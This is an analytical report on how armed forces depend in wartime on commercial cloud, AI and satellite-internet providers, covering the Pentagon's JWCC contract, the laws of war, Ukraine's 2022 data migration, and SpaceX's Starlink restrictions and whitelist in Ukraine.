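# Militaries' wartime dependence on commercial cloud and AI providers, and the risk of escalation

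## Why militaries turn to commercial cloud and AI when war starts

Armed forces increasingly fight with computing power, internet connections and artificial intelligence (AI) rented from private companies whose customers are mostly civilians. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine moved government data onto foreign companies' servers, and its troops came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the US company SpaceX. Israel's military used commercial cloud services during the war in Gaza. In March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles hit three data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon, whose cloud also carries some US military work (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). This dependence raises legal questions about when a company's staff and buildings become targets, and political questions about who controls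 a service that an army needs and whether the need for it can pull other countries into a war.

Providers are companies that supply cloud computing, connectivity or AI models as an ongoing service. The service stops working when the provider ends it, whereas a truck still drives after its maker stops dealing with the buyer, at least until it needs parts. Surge dependence is a military's reliance, once fighting starts, on commercial capacity that it does not own and cannot quickly replace.

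Militaries turn to commercial cloud companies when war starts largely because their demand for computing rises so quickly. Within days, a war produces far more drone video, intercepted radio traffic, satellite images and unit reports than the military handles in peacetime. Buying servers, housing them and finding power for them takes months. A large cloud company already has machines running and can reassign them. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement*, which sets out what the Pentagon's main cloud suppliers must deliver, describes "hyperscale" companies as typically having millions of processors and exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). It also requires that a single rented server go from switched off to taking instructions in under ten seconds, excluding the time its operating system takes to start.

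Governments often own only a few data centres, and concentrating systems in them is risky. South Korea gathered more than a thousand military computer systems into one Defense Integrated Data Center. North Korean hackers broke into it in 2016 and took about 235 gigabytes of classified files, according to *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025). A commercial owner might not have kept them out either. The big companies' advantage is more that they have many sites, while a state with one or two has little to fall back on if it loses one.

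The most capable general-purpose AI models are also scarce, because their developers, the frontier labs, mostly keep the weights (the numbers that encode what a model learned in training) to themselves and sell access. A defence ministry with ample computers of its own still cannot run such a model without the company's agreement. It can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, but these models are usually less capable.

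### What a military rents, and who can switch it off

Connectivity is the layer that a provider can shut off fastest. A satellite internet operator has to authorise each terminal on its network, so it can block one terminal, or every terminal in an area, with a software command that takes effect within minutes. Troops who lose the link need different equipment delivered to them.

In cloud storage and computing, the provider owns the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides each physical machine among customers, and it can suspend an account about as fast as a satellite operator can block a terminal. Customers can protect themselves in part. Under the Pentagon's contract, the military can hold the only encryption keys to its stored data, which prevents the company from reading the data and lets the military make it unreadable by destroying the keys. The company can still turn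 off the machines that hold the data.

The Department of Defense, as the customer, can also cut off service. It requires the ability to turn any cloud service on or off for some or all of its users. It also requires an optional mode that suspends further purchases when a unit reaches its spending limit, so that officials do not break the law by spending money Congress has not authorised. The contract forbids the company to delete stored data when the limit is reached.

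If an AI model runs on the developer's own machines or a cloud partner's, the developer can cut off a customer by cancelling its credentials. The developer can also leave the service on but change what the model will do. Claude, the AI model of the US company Anthropic, runs on Amazon's cloud for some US intelligence work, as Kahn notes, so a failure or refusal at either company could interrupt it. A copy inside a closed government network is harder for the developer to reach, so the customer is more likely to lose updates and technical help, over weeks or months.

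Integrating software runs on top of the cloud and the AI models. It combines feeds from many sensors and databases on one screen and passes questions to the models. Palantir, a US software company, is the best-known supplier, and its Maven Smart System does this for the US military. If a military falls out with the vendor, an installed copy can keep working for some time, but without the engineers who keep it connected to other systems. If the underlying cloud or model becomes unavailable, the software loses functions immediately.

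Governments and enemies, as well as the companies themselves, can affect whether these services keep running. A provider's home state, whose law governs it, can order it to stop serving a customer or to continue. The host state, where the data centres stand, can close them or cut their power, and an enemy can bomb them.

How quickly a military can replace the service matters as much as how quickly it can lose it. The Pentagon's contract requires each company to offer links to the military's networks with a total capacity of at least 40 gigabits per second on every continent except Antarctica. At that rate, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes a little over two days. Software takes longer to move because programs written around one company's databases and tools usually need rework before they run on another's. The work statement provides for a "portability plan", with instructions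 for moving data from one cloud to another, but a company has to supply one only when an individual order requires it.

### Where the machines stand

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, each a cluster in one area. A region contains several availability zones with separate power and network connections, so that if one zone fails, its work can shift to another. How smoothly this happens depends on the customer's preparations, and a customer who keeps everything in one zone has nothing to shift to. In 2021, a fire at a data centre of the French cloud company OVHcloud took about 3.6 million websites offline, according to Rough. Separate zones guard against local accidents like this, but a customer needs a second region to guard against trouble that affects a whole area. The Pentagon's contract therefore requires at least three data centres at every classification level, two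 of them at least 400 miles (about 640 kilometres) apart, on separate power grids and inside US customs territory.

The delay between a request and its answer, called latency, grows with distance. Light travels through glass fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server 5,000 kilometres away takes at least about 50 milliseconds to reply. That delay hardly matters for a population register, a supply database or an analyst reading a report. A country under bombardment can therefore make its records a good deal safer by keeping them abroad, with little loss of speed.

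Armies carry computers towards the front, a zone soldiers call the tactical edge, mainly because communication links are limited and unreliable. The time signals take to travel is usually a smaller reason. Drone video uses a lot of bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry, and an enemy jams or cuts links. A computer near the drone can process the video and send back a few coordinates instead of hours of film, and it can keep working when the link fails.

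The Department of Defense requires its cloud companies to supply devices that a person can carry and a transportable data centre that can go aboard an aircraft carrier. AI tools on these devices must let operators train and use models without a connection, and a disconnected device may lose only the functions that need a live link. The largest language models need racks of specialised chips, so portable devices generally run smaller models. The contract also obliges companies to keep control of their infrastructure at all times, except for disconnected edge devices, which a company cannot turn off remotely.

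### The contracts behind the surge

An army can rent cloud services quickly in wartime only if it has already chosen suppliers, agreed prices and cleared the suppliers' staff and buildings for secret material. The US military does this through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), an indefinite-delivery contract, which fixes the suppliers and terms but leaves the quantities to later orders. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle hold the contract and compete for each order.

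Sources differ on when the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract began. The Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's IT agency, gives the award date as 7 December 2022 in *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract awarded*. Demarest (2022), in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*, reported that same day that the Pentagon had just published the selections. (JEDI was an earlier plan for a single supplier, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2021.) The other dates come from a Department of Defense press briefing on 8 December and from copies of the work statement. One copy lists an assumed start date of 28 November 2022, and another Department of Defense copy lists 30 June. Officials had planned to announce the winners in April but did not do so until December.

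The four companies share a ceiling of $9 billion through June 2028, Federal News Network reported. The Pentagon guaranteed each company only $100,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon to Build Pentagon Cloud*. By August 2023 the military had placed 13 orders worth just over $200 million over their lifetimes, according to Defense News' *Orders flooding in on Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract* (2023). The total had passed $3 billion before the successor contract went out to bid, DefenseScoop reported. These sums show that the military is moving onto commercial clouds, but not how much of the spending, if any, reflects wartime demand rather than the routine replacement of old systems.

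In September 2026, DISA invited offers for a larger successor contract, worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years, according to *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026). The contract is open only to US-based hyperscale companies and covers AI and services at the tactical edge.

Under the JWCC, each company must report every month how many processor cores are idle and available in each zone, and what share of its total capacity the military is using. The Pentagon can therefore see roughly how much more capacity it could use in an emergency. Each company must also offer the military whatever it sells to the public, in a version that works the same way and costs no more. This lets the armed forces keep up with commercial technology, but it also makes them dependent on it.

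The contract favours the state on questions of control. When the Pentagon directs a change to address a critical security flaw or a national security need, the company must begin carrying it out within eight hours, and a company that loses control of its infrastructure risks having its contract terminated. But the hardware stays with the company. Rough, a cloud engineer, complains that critical military functions now depend on service-level agreements, the standard commercial promises about how often a service will work. He is partly right, since the JWCC requires availability above 99.9 per cent and no worse than the commercial standard, and 99.9 per cent permits almost nine hours of failure a year. But the contract also adds military requirements, and some units buy extra protection. In June 2026 the Department of the Navy (2026) announced JWCC orders that include private infrastructure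 and dedicated connections, to reduce its reliance on any single point.

It is not entirely clear how far military and civilian computing share the same machines. Kahn writes that the JWCC runs on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, but this description fits unclassified work best. Secret and top-secret services need data centres with their own security clearance, although the contract lets a company put these on the same site as unclassified ones.

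### The legal rules

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight it. It applies regardless of who started the war or why.

The principle of **distinction** allows parties to attack only military objectives, not civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, and some states outside the treaty accept it as customary law, according to *Military objectives*, a legal reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. In case of doubt, the treaty requires parties to presume that an object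 normally in civilian use is civilian. A dual-use object, which serves military and civilian users at once, can qualify as a military objective. States disagree about whether data counts as an "object". Denmark, Chile and Israel hold that it generally does not, while Finland, Germany, Norway and Romania extend the protection of civilian objects to civilian data.

Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Whether an attack breaks this rule depends on what the attacker could foresee beforehand, not on the outcome.

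The principle of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to check their targets and to choose means, methods and timing that spare civilians. Defenders must also do what is feasible to protect civilians and civilian objects under their control from the effects of enemy attacks.

Civilians, including a company's employees, are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Much of what helps an army does not count as **direct participation in hostilities**, and lawyers use separate tests of harm, causation and connection to the conflict to decide what does.

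A **party to the conflict**, or belligerent, is a state or organised armed group that is legally at war. An armed conflict between states begins when one uses armed force against another. A company does not become a party merely by selling to one.

Under the law of neutrality, a state outside an international armed conflict must not take part in the fighting or let the belligerents use its territory for military operations, and the belligerents must respect that territory. The classic rules, in the Hague Conventions of 1907, place these duties on states. They do not generally require a neutral state to stop its private companies from selling to a belligerent.

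## Ukraine's move to foreign clouds in 2022

According to *Defending Ukraine* (2022), Microsoft's account of the first four months of the war, Ukraine's government ran entirely on servers in government buildings a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. A data protection law barred public bodies from using the public cloud, meaning commercial providers' shared machines. An invading army could have bombed or captured the servers that held the country's tax, property and population records.

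A bill to allow cloud services had been before parliament since December 2019. Parliament passed it on 17 February 2022 with 232 votes, according to the European Business Association's *EBA welcomes the adoption of the Law on Cloud Services* (2022). The law took effect only on 16 September, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's 2024 regulatory impact analysis, *Аналіз регуляторного впливу до проекту постанови Кабінету Міністрів України*, although Amazon and Microsoft both present the February vote as the step that let the data leave. On 12 March, the Cabinet adopted an emergency measure letting state and local authorities place their systems in clouds outside Ukraine, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*. Six days later, the Verkhovna Rada's *Ukraine strengthens its cybersecurity under the martial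 law* (2022) announced a separate wartime law to the same effect. It is unclear what authorised the transfer of any state data that left in the first two weeks of the war, before either measure existed.

The government also allowed backups of the main registers to be stored abroad, either in foreign clouds or on physical storage media in Ukrainian diplomatic missions. Transparency International Ukraine reported that this permission was to last until six months after martial law ended.

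### How the data travelled

On 24 February, the day of the invasion, Amazon staff met Ukrainian officials at the embassy in London, according to The Stack. They discussed bringing Snowballs, Amazon's rugged, suitcase-sized storage devices, into Ukraine. The first set reached Kraków on Saturday morning and arrived in Ukraine that night and early on Sunday, according to Amazon's own *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present and build its future*. The set consisted of three devices sent from Dublin, each able to hold up to 80 terabytes, according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022).

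The *Los Angeles Times* article *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022) describes how officials copied data from government servers onto Amazon's Snowball storage devices, which were then taken out of the country so the data could be loaded into Amazon's cloud. Moving disks by road can be quicker than using a network. Sending 80 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes more than a week, even without interruptions.

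Three full Snowball devices hold at most 240 terabytes. By the fourth month of the war Amazon had taken in more than 10 petabytes, about forty times as much, so the rest must have needed more devices, repeat trips or network transfers. Not all of it was state data, since it came from 24 universities, a large online school and dozens of companies as well as 42 government authorities. PrivatBank, which serves 40 per cent of the population, moved 4 petabytes and 270 applications off 3,500 servers in under 45 days. If Amazon's total includes the bank's data, the bank accounts for up to two-fifths of it.

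Microsoft worked with more than 90 digital officers across the Ukrainian government and within ten weeks had moved many of the central government's most important systems to data centres around Europe. It said it had helped 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies but, unlike Amazon, did not say how much data it had moved. Google's best-known contribution was extending Project Shield to Ukrainian government websites. This free service filters out the floods of traffic that attackers use to knock websites offline. dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services* quoted Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister of digital transformation, as saying that more than 100 state registers and other systems were in the cloud by February 2025.

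The most quoted verdict on the move also comes from Fedorov, who said that a decision by Amazon's leadership "saved the Ukrainian government and economy". He said this while thanking Amazon, a donor, at the company's own annual conference. The evidence supports a narrower claim about what the move achieved.

### What the move protected

Microsoft says that a Ukrainian government data centre was an early target of Russian cruise missiles, but it does not name the site, date the attack or describe the damage. The company argues that missiles and destructive malware had limited effect partly because the government had spread its systems across the public cloud. The transfer took about ten weeks, so many government systems must still have been running on servers in Ukraine when the first missiles landed, and the move can explain only part of the limited effect in the first weeks.

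The benefit is easier to see at Kherson's National Technical University, which lost its campus to Russian troops but went on teaching online. During the occupation, it moved more than 20 terabytes of student records, research and core systems to the cloud, according to Microsoft's announcement of its latest aid (2026).

Maksym Ageev, head of the Ukrainian cloud company De Novo, thinks many organisations moved to foreign clouds out of panic. In dev.ua's *Does Trump have a red button from AWS?*, a 2026 interview, he noted that one large Ukrainian bank moved abroad in early 2022, another stayed, and both work normally. Ageev competes with Amazon and Microsoft for customers, and one bank's survival does not show that staying was safe. Russia's 2026 strikes on data centres inside Ukraine also weaken his case. Diia, the government's app for public services, supports it better, because the app runs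 across three data centres and can survive the loss of one, wherever they are located.

Neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's account of the migration reports a physical Russian attack on a data centre outside Ukraine. By June 2022 Microsoft had detected Russian attempts to break into 128 organisations in 42 other countries, a fifth of them in the IT sector, although Russia kept its destructive malware inside Ukraine. A missile fired at a data centre in a NATO country would have risked war with the whole alliance. That risk probably protected Ukraine's data better than anything the companies did, but Ukraine does not control it. Ageev asks what would happen to tax records kept in Poland if Russia attacked Poland.

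### From civil records to the fighting

The companies' help soon extended from civilian records, such as land registers and diplomas, to systems closer to the war. On 23 February, hours before the ground invasion, Microsoft's security staff detected an attack on 19 government and infrastructure bodies using Foxblade, a "wiper" that destroys the data on a computer. By June they had seen attempts to use eight destructive programs against 48 Ukrainian agencies and enterprises. They could often write a signature for a piece of malware within hours and send it to devices across the country, so that protective software could recognise the malware.

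Microsoft also changed settings on Ukrainian computers directly. A Windows security feature called controlled folder access stops untrusted programs from altering files, and normally an organisation's own administrators turn it on. The Ukrainian government used special legal measures to let Microsoft do it remotely, on devices throughout the government and across the country. Employees of a foreign company were thus helping to run the defences of a state at war. (Whether such work can cost them their legal protection from attack is a question for a later section.)

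Some of the networks under attack mattered to the army. A Russian military hacking group was already active in the railways' computer networks when Russian missiles hit railway substations in Lviv, a hub for weapons and humanitarian aid, on 3 May 2022. Anyone who kept those networks running was helping to move weapons as well as aid.

Microsoft concluded that the defences had withstood attacks far more often than they had failed, though it was assessing its own products. It still provides cyber defence free of charge under the aid programme it renewed in June 2026.

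Delta is Ukraine's military battle-management system. It puts information from drones, satellites and troops on a shared digital map, which commanders use to locate the enemy and plan attacks. In February 2023 the Cabinet approved Delta for use across the armed forces and allowed its cloud components to be hosted outside Ukraine. Delta runs in the public cloud, on servers that the Ukrainian military neither owns nor operates, according to *Cloud Capabilities and Obstacles to Adoption for NATO*, by the British defence think tank RUSI.

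It is hard for outsiders to check how well this has worked during the war. In the RUSI study *European Cloud Adoption for National Security*, Jarnecki (2025) found that cloud hosting had kept both government registers and battlefield systems running despite sustained cyber and physical attack. Amazon's cloud division supported the project, though Jarnecki states that the research was independent. The study relies largely on 51 anonymous interviews, and Jarnecki notes that detailed evidence on providers' performance and outages is scarce.

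Fedorov said in the Kyiv Independent's *Minister* that Microsoft's free services also cover the military. In June 2026, by then defence minister, he credited Microsoft with providing cloud infrastructure for "essential government and security operations". Neither statement identifies the military systems involved, so they don't show how much of the fighting would stop if Microsoft withdrew.

Palantir, whose software helps officers find and choose targets, has made the boldest claim about a company's part in the fighting. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Reuters in early 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Ukraine's use of the software for targeting is well established, but the strike records that could confirm Karp's claim about its share are secret.

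Palantir's ties to the people who built Ukraine's digital war effort have since become financial. After the government dismissed Fedorov as defence minister, he started a defence-technology company with Karp, Palantir's chief executive, as its first major investor (Murdoch, 2026, *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing*). Gonzalez (2026) writes in *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm* that the venture may anger Ukraine's European supporters because Ukrainian expertise is now likely to go to US firms instead.

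### Who pays, and for how long

Microsoft has given most of its help free. In June 2022 it valued its total support at $239 million, including $107 million for moving the government to the cloud. The total passed $400 million that November, according to Microsoft's *Extending our vital technology support for Ukraine* (2022), and $700 million by June 2026. These totals include aid to refugees and non-profit groups, and Microsoft itself sets the value of the services it gives away.

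Ukraine's digital ministry counted more than $500 million in aid from Microsoft in 2023, another $100 million in 2024 and $100 million for 2025, according to *Microsoft to continue supporting Ukraine in 2025 by providing free cloud services* (Volokita, 2025). Added to the 2022 aid, those sums would be well over Microsoft's own total, so the $500 million is more likely a running total than the aid for 2023 alone.

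The donations have end dates. In January 2025 Ukraine had a promise of free service until the end of that year. The current promise, which Microsoft announced in June 2026, runs to the end of 2027, with no commitment after that. Unless the donor extends the free service again, a government that has rebuilt its registers around the donor's software will have to pay for it or move the registers again.

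Ukraine's allies have paid for part of Amazon's help to state agencies and the armed forces, Ageev told dev.ua. One channel for allied money is the IT Coalition, a group of countries that funds digital equipment and services for Ukraine's forces. Luxembourg administers the contributions and a NATO agency makes the purchases. The coalition has paid for licences and equipment for Delta's developers, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Equipment, licenses and digital services*. It has raised more than €1.2 billion since September 2023, according to the ministry's *IT Coalition to accelerate technology procurement*. It is unclear how much of this goes to cloud services. Where allies pay for those services, Ukraine depends on their budgets as well as on the provider.

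Ageev says customers who took free credits early in the war later received enormous bills, after they had built their systems on tools they could not do without. As a competitor, he has an obvious interest in saying so. Jarnecki, whose project had Amazon's support, thinks people often overstate both this kind of technical lock-in and the danger from the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data that US companies hold abroad. But like Ageev, he treats dependence itself and exposure to geopolitics as substantial risks.

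The Ukrainian government has come to a similar view, though it is not moving all its data back to Ukraine. In February 2025 it adopted rules that let state registers stay in foreign data centres after the war, dev.ua reported. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's 2026 draft policy, *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років* (a concept for developing cloud services in 2026–2031), would divide systems among several providers and locations. State secrets and the most critical data would stay in Ukraine, in underground or hardened data centres. Less sensitive systems could use commercial clouds. Backups of critical data would go to "data embassies", sites abroad that host governments would treat much like diplomatic premises and where only Ukraine would control access.

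Public bodies would not switch to this arrangement until 2029–2031. According to the ministry's explanatory note, *Пояснювальна записка до проєкту розпорядження Кабінету Міністрів України*, the draft needs no additional budget money, which is hard to reconcile with building bomb-resistant data centres. Under the draft, private investment and foreign aid would help pay for them. The draft also leaves military systems to the Ministry of Defence, so it would not by itself reduce Delta's dependence on servers that the armed forces do not own.

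## Starlink in Ukraine and who decides where it works

Delta and the other systems that Ukraine runs on foreign servers are little use to a drone crew without an internet connection, and near the front that connection has mostly been Starlink. About an hour before the ground invasion on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the US company Viasat and used by the Ukrainian military, and disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. Two days later, Fedorov publicly asked Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, for Starlink terminals. Musk had the service working over Ukraine within hours, and the first truckload of terminals arrived on 28 February.

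Troops soon used the terminals for much more than messages. Drone crews streamed video to command posts, where officers picked targets and sent the coordinates to artillery units over the same network. Ukrainian engineers then mounted terminals on the weapons themselves. An ordinary radio-controlled drone has to stay within range of its operator or a relay, but a drone with a satellite link can fly or sail much further and is harder to jam from the ground. The analyst Sidharth Kaushal explained in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that the antennas on sea drones help operators steer and identify targets by video. The Ukrainian military has acquired hundreds of thousands of terminals, according to Kolomychenko's *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (2026).

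### How SpaceX controls coverage

Starlink divides the ground into hexagonal cells. SpaceX can block individual terminals, cut off service in a whole cell, or set a speed above which a moving terminal loses its connection.

Closing a cell cuts off everyone in it. This keeps Russian troops in occupied territory off the network, but it also disconnects Ukrainian troops who advance into the cell, often when they most need a connection. Someone then has to tell SpaceX where the front line has moved, which an attacking army would rather keep secret. Blocking individual terminals avoids this problem but requires an accurate list of who owns each one. A speed limit needs no list and mainly affects drones and vehicles.

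### Kherson and Crimea, 2022

In late September 2022, Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops near Beryslav, in the southern region of Kherson. Musk told a senior engineer at SpaceX's California offices to cut coverage in the area, according to three people familiar with the order. The order also covered other areas under Russian occupation. Reuters published the sources' account in July 2025, and Deccan Herald reprinted it as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Employees disabled at least 100 terminals, whose cells disappeared from the company's internal coverage map, according to a summary of the Reuters report by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti.

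Front-line units lost their connection, which disabled drones and disrupted artillery, according to Zadorozhnyy's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. One unnamed Ukrainian military source told Reuters that the outage was partly to blame for the failed encirclement. Reuters' sources said Musk ordered the shutdown because he feared that a successful Ukrainian advance would provoke a Russian nuclear strike. US officials had the same worry that autumn.

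SpaceX told Reuters that the agency's reporting was inaccurate but did not say which part. Musk's best-known denial was more general and came earlier, in March 2025, when he wrote that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals", however much he disagreed with policy on Ukraine.

The three sources agree about Musk's order, but there is less evidence of its military effect. Ukraine retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson in November 2022, so at most the outage delayed the liberation of the area and let more Russian troops escape. When the *Financial Times* reported Starlink failures on the southern front in October 2022, a Ukrainian volunteer who supplied terminals attributed them to SpaceX's efforts to keep Russian forces off the network as the front moved. That could explain some of the outages that autumn, but not an order from Musk during an attack.

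The Crimea decision, from the same month, is often confused with this one. Ukraine had sent sea drones with Starlink terminals towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, and they lost their connection near the coast. According to Walter Isaacson's corrected account, coverage around Crimea was already off, and Musk had refused a request from Ukrainian officials to extend it. Musk confirmed the refusal and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk had first said that Musk ordered engineers to turn coverage off.

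SpaceX reportedly withdrew a service that troops were already using in Kherson, whereas off Crimea it declined to provide a new one. An army can plan around a known gap in coverage, but not around one that opens during an attack. As a second reason for the Crimea refusal, Musk said US sanctions barred SpaceX from turning on service there without government permission, and that he would have complied with a presidential order to do so. By his account, the decision was partly up to the US government, which had not made one.

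### The Pentagon becomes a customer

In September 2022, SpaceX told the Pentagon in a letter that it could not keep paying for Ukraine's Starlink service indefinitely, CNN reported the following month. Musk then said the company would keep paying anyway. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones because it had never meant the service to be used as a weapon.

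In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine, but kept the terms secret. *The New York Times* reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon, rather than SpaceX, decide where in Ukraine they would work. The Ukrainian military later also gained access to Starshield, SpaceX's version of the service for governments and armed forces, which relies on the Starlink satellites. This access became public in December 2024, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026).

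A government contract was supposed to make Starlink more dependable by taking the decision about where it works away from one businessman, but it did so only as long as the US government wanted Ukraine to have the service.

In February 2025, Reuters reported that US negotiators pressing Ukraine to sign over rights to its minerals had raised the possibility of cutting off the country's access to Starlink. Musk called the report false. The service continued, and Ukraine signed a revised minerals agreement at the end of April. Ukraine was also under many other kinds of US pressure, so nobody can say how much the reported threat mattered.

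The United States paused military aid to Ukraine and intelligence-sharing after Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025. On 7 March the US satellite company Maxar confirmed that the government had suspended Ukrainian users' access to a programme through which Washington supplied commercial satellite images to its partners. Maxar continued to photograph Ukraine, and its other customers kept their access. Ukraine lost the images because the US government held the contract and managed the accounts. Washington agreed to lift the wider pause on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted a US proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

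Two days before that, Musk had written that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off, though he promised in the same series of posts never to do so. A global Starlink failure on 24 July 2025 briefly tested the claim. Ukrainian drone commanders reported losing the connection along the whole front for about two and a half hours. The front held, but the outage was too short to show much about how the army would manage without Starlink for a month.

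### The whitelist of February 2026

Russian troops also came to depend on Starlink, although SpaceX has never sold it in Russia. Intermediaries bought terminals abroad, registered them under other people's names and sent them to units in occupied Ukraine. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that Russian forces were using the terminals to communicate between fixed positions by the end of 2023. In December 2025 they began using them to guide drones on a large scale. Kolomychenko writes that these drones could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the lines. On 26 January 2026, one of them circled over Kyiv for several hours.

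SpaceX and Ukraine responded within days. SpaceX first cut the connection of any terminal moving faster than roughly 75 to 90 kilometres per hour, just below the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones Russia was using, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*. A whitelist of approved terminals followed. Under rules in force since 2 February, a terminal anywhere in Ukraine works only if its identifiers are on the list. Ukraine decides which terminals to include, and SpaceX blocks the rest. Civilians register through post offices, public service centres or the Diia app, and military users register through Delta.

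SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on 5 February. The cutoff is the closest thing in the war to an experiment on surge dependence, because Russia's army lost a commercial service on a known date while Ukraine's largely kept it. At first, officials updated the list of registered terminals only once a day, and some Ukrainian units lost their connection while they waited. But *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, by the Polish research institute OSW, cites Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence ministry adviser, as saying that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time.

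Ukrainian officials said the effect on Russia was enormous. Beskrestnov called it a disaster for the enemy and said that all command of Russian troops had failed and assaults had stopped in many areas. The government's strategic communications centre reported that, over the previous two years, Russia had come to rely on Starlink for nearly all its operational command. TWZ could not verify a pro-Ukrainian partisan group's claim that Russian units without communications had fired on each other and killed 12 of their own men.

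Russian commentators are better sources, since they had no reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian success. Andrey Medvedev, a Moscow politician and state broadcasting executive, wrote of "a hellish mess". The pro-war Telegram channel Two Majors said troops had relied on smuggled terminals because they were easier to set up than fibre-optic cable or radio relays. Some soldiers asked for donations to buy replacement equipment.

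The fighting that week was more mixed. On 8 and 9 February, Ukrainian forces attacked in the east of Zaporizhzhia region and, by one account, advanced about five kilometres into Russian positions near Dobropillia. DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front, disputed this, saying Russia had never fully held those positions. OSW's report, which runs to 10 February, describes continued Russian gains elsewhere, including south-east of Sloviansk, in Kostiantynivka and around Kupiansk, and the capture of Shakhove after months of fighting.

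The Russian terminals went dead along the whole front, but Russian forces kept advancing in some places. Some of these gains probably came from fighting that Russia had nearly won before 5 February, and a unit can finish taking a town with ordinary radios. Even so, the claim that all command had failed cannot be right. More plausibly, the loss slowed Russian units and made them less coordinated, and Ukraine took advantage of this in one area where it was able to attack. Ukraine may also have planned that attack before the cut-off, in which case the whitelist helped the attack rather than caused it.

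A second disruption to Russian communications makes the later evidence harder to interpret. On 10 February, Russia's internet regulator began to slow down Telegram, the messaging app that Russian units used to send coordinates, share drone video and organise air defence. The slowdown came too late to explain what happened between 5 and 9 February. It could have added to Russian difficulties afterwards, although the authorities agreed to postpone it in the war zone while troops moved to a state-backed app. Starlink's speed limit also complicates the evidence, because it hampered Russian drones even where someone had kept a terminal connected.

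Russia also began replacing the service within days. On 9 February, Beskrestnov, who had earlier described a disaster, said Russian forces were sending large numbers of their own terminals to the front to connect through the Yamal and Express satellites. For drones, Russian forces made more use of mesh networks, in which each radio passes on signals for the others. The satellite substitutes are slower than Starlink because Yamal and Express are geostationary, about 36,000 kilometres up, while Starlink's satellites orbit at around 550 kilometres. Kolomychenko expected the restrictions to cause "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems", because Russian troops still had military radios and fibre-optic cable behind the lines.

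Others tried to get back onto the network by recruiting Ukrainian citizens to register smuggled terminals, and bots on Telegram offered remote activation. Ukraine later found that one Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals, according to Khimich. He argues that a service on general sale to civilians can never reliably keep an enemy out, so a government must either restrict civilian purchases or accept some abuse. The whitelist is a compromise between the two, and its weak point is the identity check at the post office counter.

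### The limits on Ukraine, October and November 2026

SpaceX's speed limit against Russian drones applied by default to every terminal in Ukraine, but Ukraine's armed forces could exceed it because their Starshield accounts were exempt. On the night of 13–14 October 2026, that exemption stopped working properly. Ukrainian units reported that terminals lost their connection at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres per hour, according to Militarnyi. By 15 October the connection held at up to 160 kilometres per hour, and the limit stayed there. On 24 October the Ministry of Defence confirmed in *Ukraine's Ministry of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed* (2026) that terminals were working above 400 kilometres per hour again.

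A limit of 160 kilometres per hour does the most harm in air defence. Russia's Shahed attack drones cruise at around 180 kilometres per hour, so an interceptor that depends on Starshield loses its connection before it can catch one from behind. Ukrainian officials said that the limit also complicated strikes on Russian supply lines in occupied territory. Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons wrote in a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks on Ukraine during the disruption. They did not estimate how many more Ukraine would have stopped if its interceptors could have flown at full speed, and no public data would support such an estimate. The drone battalion that Militarnyi interviewed said that it was coping, though with difficulty, and one member said they had all expected this to happen eventually.

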